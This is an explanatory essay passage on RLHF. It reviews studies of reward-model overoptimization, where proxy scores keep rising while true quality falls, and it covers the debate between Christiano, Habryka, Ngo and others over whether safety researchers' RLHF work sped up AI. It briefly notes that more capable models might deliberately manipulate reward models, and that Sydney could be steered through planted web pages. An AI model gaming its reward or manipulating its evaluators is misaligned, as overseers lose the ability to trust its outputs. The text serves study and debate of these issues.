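With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

filtering: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

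reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Reinforcement learning drifted much further than filtering for the same gain, but it also drifted further before declining, so Gao and colleagues warned against using drift to compare the two. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked similar. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores, then reached a higher peak gold score than filtering. If reinforcement learning broke the link between rating and quality in the way Dalrymple feared, its gold score should have peaked lower.

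These runs, which used no KL penalty, give Shlegeris some of the support he wanted. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, it raised the proxy score for a given amount of drift but not the gold score, and it worked much like stopping training early. They cautioned that this could depend on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early, and notes that the usual training algorithm already restrains each step. So in practice, the penalty may do less to select a better kind of change than the bell-curve example suggests.

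Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared filtering with the formula. They took 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and either kept the highest-rated of n answers or reweighted all of them by exp(r/β). A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Under both methods, the best gold score a developer could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. For the smallest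 proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation under filtering and 99.1% under reweighting. The result supports Shlegeris's comparison of the ideal methods, but it can't show whether real training matches the ideal, because Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers and didn't train a language model on the rewards.

Dalrymple had a more basic objection to this kind of evidence. He distinguished the learned reward, a human's thumbs-up or thumbs-down click, and the verdict a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. The gold score corresponds to the click, and he was worried about the gap between the click and the group's verdict. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment leaves out that gap. They also expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models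 could. Shlegeris, who had brought up the experiment in the discussion, doubted that it would change his or Dalrymple's mind much about the long term.

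## Did RLHF research speed up AI, and would it have happened without safety researchers?

Critics argue that RLHF research did harm because it made AI easier to sell, which attracted investment, which in turn brings AGI sooner and leaves less time for alignment work. A defender can dispute any of these steps, or accept them all and reply that somebody else would have developed RLHF at about the same time.

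Shlegeris mostly accepted that RLHF research sped up AI, thinking mainly of the work behind ChatGPT. But he was less convinced than the typical LessWrong commenter that speeding up AGI was bad at that time.

Shlegeris valued the first papers because they got RLHF started early, and he wasn't sure what better experiments those researchers could have run. Christiano also doubted that holding back the research would have done much good. A company that runs into a problem RLHF can fix will use RLHF later, or some cruder fix, and is unlikely to look for a deep solution instead.

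It is a little awkward to praise safety researchers for starting early while doubting that their work sped up AI. They gained less by starting early if any company could have added some RLHF whenever it wanted. But if the method needed years of careful work, that work probably helped the companies too.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano started working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and left at the start of 2021. In his January 2023 defence, he said he had long been interested in methods that go beyond RLHF. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for mundane reasons. They therefore had no interest in how it might fail on more capable systems. The more ambitious methods also learn from expensive evaluations, so nobody could build them until the basic version worked.

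He thought the work had been useful in several ways. It is hard to persuade people that RLHF won't fix a speculative problem when nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem. Debate and recursive reward modelling have the same main component as RLHF, a reward model that learns from an expensive overseer. Much older alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed impractically many ratings, so finding out that it didn't helped researchers choose what to work on.

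In the comments, Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit small models. Christiano found this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. It seriously weakens his case, because the main benefit of having RLHF early was an earlier start on the work that followed.

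On the costs, he argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He wrote that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody was also more certain to develop it. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it, so he expected them to account for a small part of its progress.

Christiano also argued that delay creates an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up and is then released abruptly. If developers avoid making models useful, people underestimate them for longer, and progress is faster and more sudden once they notice. Low spending also creates an overhang. Christiano preferred a world where training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because the cheaper world has more room left to scale up quickly.

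Christiano's argument depends on his belief that most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. Suppose that without early RLHF work there would be 60 months of ordinary progress followed by 12 months with nearly dangerous systems, and that the work shortens the first period to 51 months and lengthens the second to 15. AGI comes six months sooner, but researchers get three more of the months that matter most. The gain equals the loss if a late month is worth three early ones. Christiano expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, but he did not claim that they outweighed it.

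### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

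He had been arguing about this for two years and remembered the other side's position differently. People had told him that RLHF was not holding back commercial use, but also that their work on it mattered because it might well not get done otherwise. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped, and that the point was to have it sooner.

Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable because the effects of everything people credit with boosting AI investment, such as Google's decisions, GPT-3 and the existence of OpenAI, add up to far more than investment actually varies. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the typical variation in investment. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for a hundred independent causes that each move it by $10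 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what they were counting. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spend internally. On that basis, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks overall.

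Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen. He thought a good part of the new money would go directly towards AGI and speed it up perhaps three to five times as much as other AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Another commenter thought the totals were too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in total. If so, either $10 billion is a much larger share than Christiano assumed, or ChatGPT's effect was smaller than Habryka thought.

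All these figures are for ChatGPT, and only part of its effect is due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half to RLHF, which gives at least four to eight weeks, without accounting for the possibility that someone else would have developed the method. Christiano attributed very little to it. In a footnote added long after publication, he made a "wild" guess at how much his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten, and thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.2–0.4% of four years is three to six days.

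Weeks of speedup may also be the wrong measure of the harm. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading labs at the time, and that regulation would be much harder with both of them racing. One commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that a run of startling products might make the public want regulation.

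### Would supervised fine-tuning have done as well?

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI differed by a few weeks, but they disagreed much more about how much RLHF contributed. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it succeeded because it was designed as an assistant for ordinary users, it was easy to try, and few people had noticed the progress in language models.

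Christiano's evidence came from two models that OpenAI already offered to developers: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control, including over controversial statements, which he regarded as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter guessed that the two methods differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. If companies decide whether to release a product mainly by its worst answers, comparing average quality doesn't measure what matters commercially.

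In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that became known as Sydney and soon drew attention for its hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural experiment in which a company used the next best method and got a product he called "economically unviable".

But this relied on a guess about Microsoft's methods, and Microsoft may have just trained the model badly. A commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had been trained with RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could try to steer it by planting pages for it to find. Habryka thought poor training data was a plausible explanation, but he doubted it enough to offer a bet. He predicted that Sydney would still fail much more badly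 than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone. Sydney is decent evidence that a chatbot without RLHF can go wrong in public, but only weak evidence about what a careful company could have achieved without it.

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, returned to the question in August 2026 in *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026). He cited the finding that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model. He took the larger model to have had supervised fine-tuning, which would make this a direct and severe test of Christiano's claim. However, Ouyang and colleagues report that the larger model was the pretrained GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning. Beating that model shows that some fine-tuning helps a great deal, which Christiano never disputed.

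Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI models, separately objected that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its labellers' tastes. Ngo first thought this changed little, then accepted that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold advantage. He still found it suspect that Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, had not discussed its results when he played down RLHF's effects.

None of this evidence compares RLHF with the best supervised training on the same model in the same chat window. The comparison between the two davinci models comes closest. It supports Christiano's view on average quality but doesn't settle Habryka's point about bad answers.

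### Who else would have built it?

Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF, and gave John Schulman as an example. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted that, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted an example of an RLHF team that was independent of Christiano and his circle. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

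DeepMind trained its own chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF and announced it two months before ChatGPT. But Ngo reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier run OpenAI's RLHF work on language models, led the project. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later recalled expecting the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". So Sparrow doesn't meet Habryka's standard, and Hassabis's doubts suggest that DeepMind might have been slower without Irving. It is still hard to conclude much from the lack of an independent team, because other companies had little reason to invent a method once OpenAI had published one that worked.

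Ngo's larger complaint is about the reasoning behind ChatGPT's launch. He expects that the people who launched it told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't, though he admits that he doesn't remember well how they justified it. The people most likely to do it instead were at DeepMind or Anthropic, and they too said that they were motivated by alignment and that others would do it anyway.

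Suppose each of three such teams correctly believes that if it stopped, the other two would release the same products only a month later. Each team's counterfactual impact is then one month, but if all three stopped, the delay might be two years. The individual estimates are correct, yet they add up to only three months. Christiano's estimate of a few days is about one person. Ngo is asking about everyone who reasoned in the same way, and their combined effect could be much larger. One commenter, who was arguing that the community mattered less than Ngo thought, still put the upper bound on its total acceleration of AI at 24 to 48 months, including the scaling of language models as well as RLHF.

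It is unclear whether so many people could have held back together, but a few tried to with a different technique. According to Ngo, the researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became widely known, but did not publicise it for fear of accelerating AI. A commenter who had pushed the research group EleutherAI to keep quiet about the same idea is now unsure whether this made any difference and whether to do it again. Other people found the technique anyway. This fits Shlegeris's view of boycotts, though chain-of-thought prompting requires no extra training of the model and is much easier to discover by accident than RLHF.

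Ngo also argued against the overhang argument. In his account, people chose an input to AI progress that they wanted to speed up, then assumed that some other input would limit progress later. They usually assumed that the final limit would be the supply of chips. But investment in hardware has since grown greatly, and many safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve its own software so quickly that the chip supply would barely slow it.

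One commenter replied that this misreads the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it reaches a given level of ability. Even if software drives the final stage, that stage should go more slowly if it starts earlier, when there are fewer chips. Another commenter answered that the final stage now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, in which case people who hurried to use up the overhang chose almost the worst possible time.

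Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave up the overhang argument in his reply to *What just happened?* but defended the rest of Christiano's case. He thought RLHF was the right first step. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or the human ratings alone had produced the result. He also thought it basically inevitable that alignment progress makes AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For him, it was therefore not enough to show that safety research sped up AI, and he asked for a more careful account of the benefits. Marks acknowledged that he has a stake in the answer, because he would have made the same choices as Christiano and ought to change his career if they did harm.

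A commenter on the previous post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, had already asked Ngo how he was assessing what would have happened without any public alignment research. Ngo told Marks that he didn't think anyone could evaluate such counterfactuals reliably. He says he is not confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that safety researchers set out to advance alignment more than capabilities, did the opposite, and found reasons to approve of it.

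Some evidence counts against that last charge, which is about motives. Christiano left OpenAI to do theoretical research nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Ngo himself wrote that he moved some way towards thinking the research had been "a reasonable bet at the time" after he learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most prominent pessimists, had praised an early RLHF paper from OpenAI.
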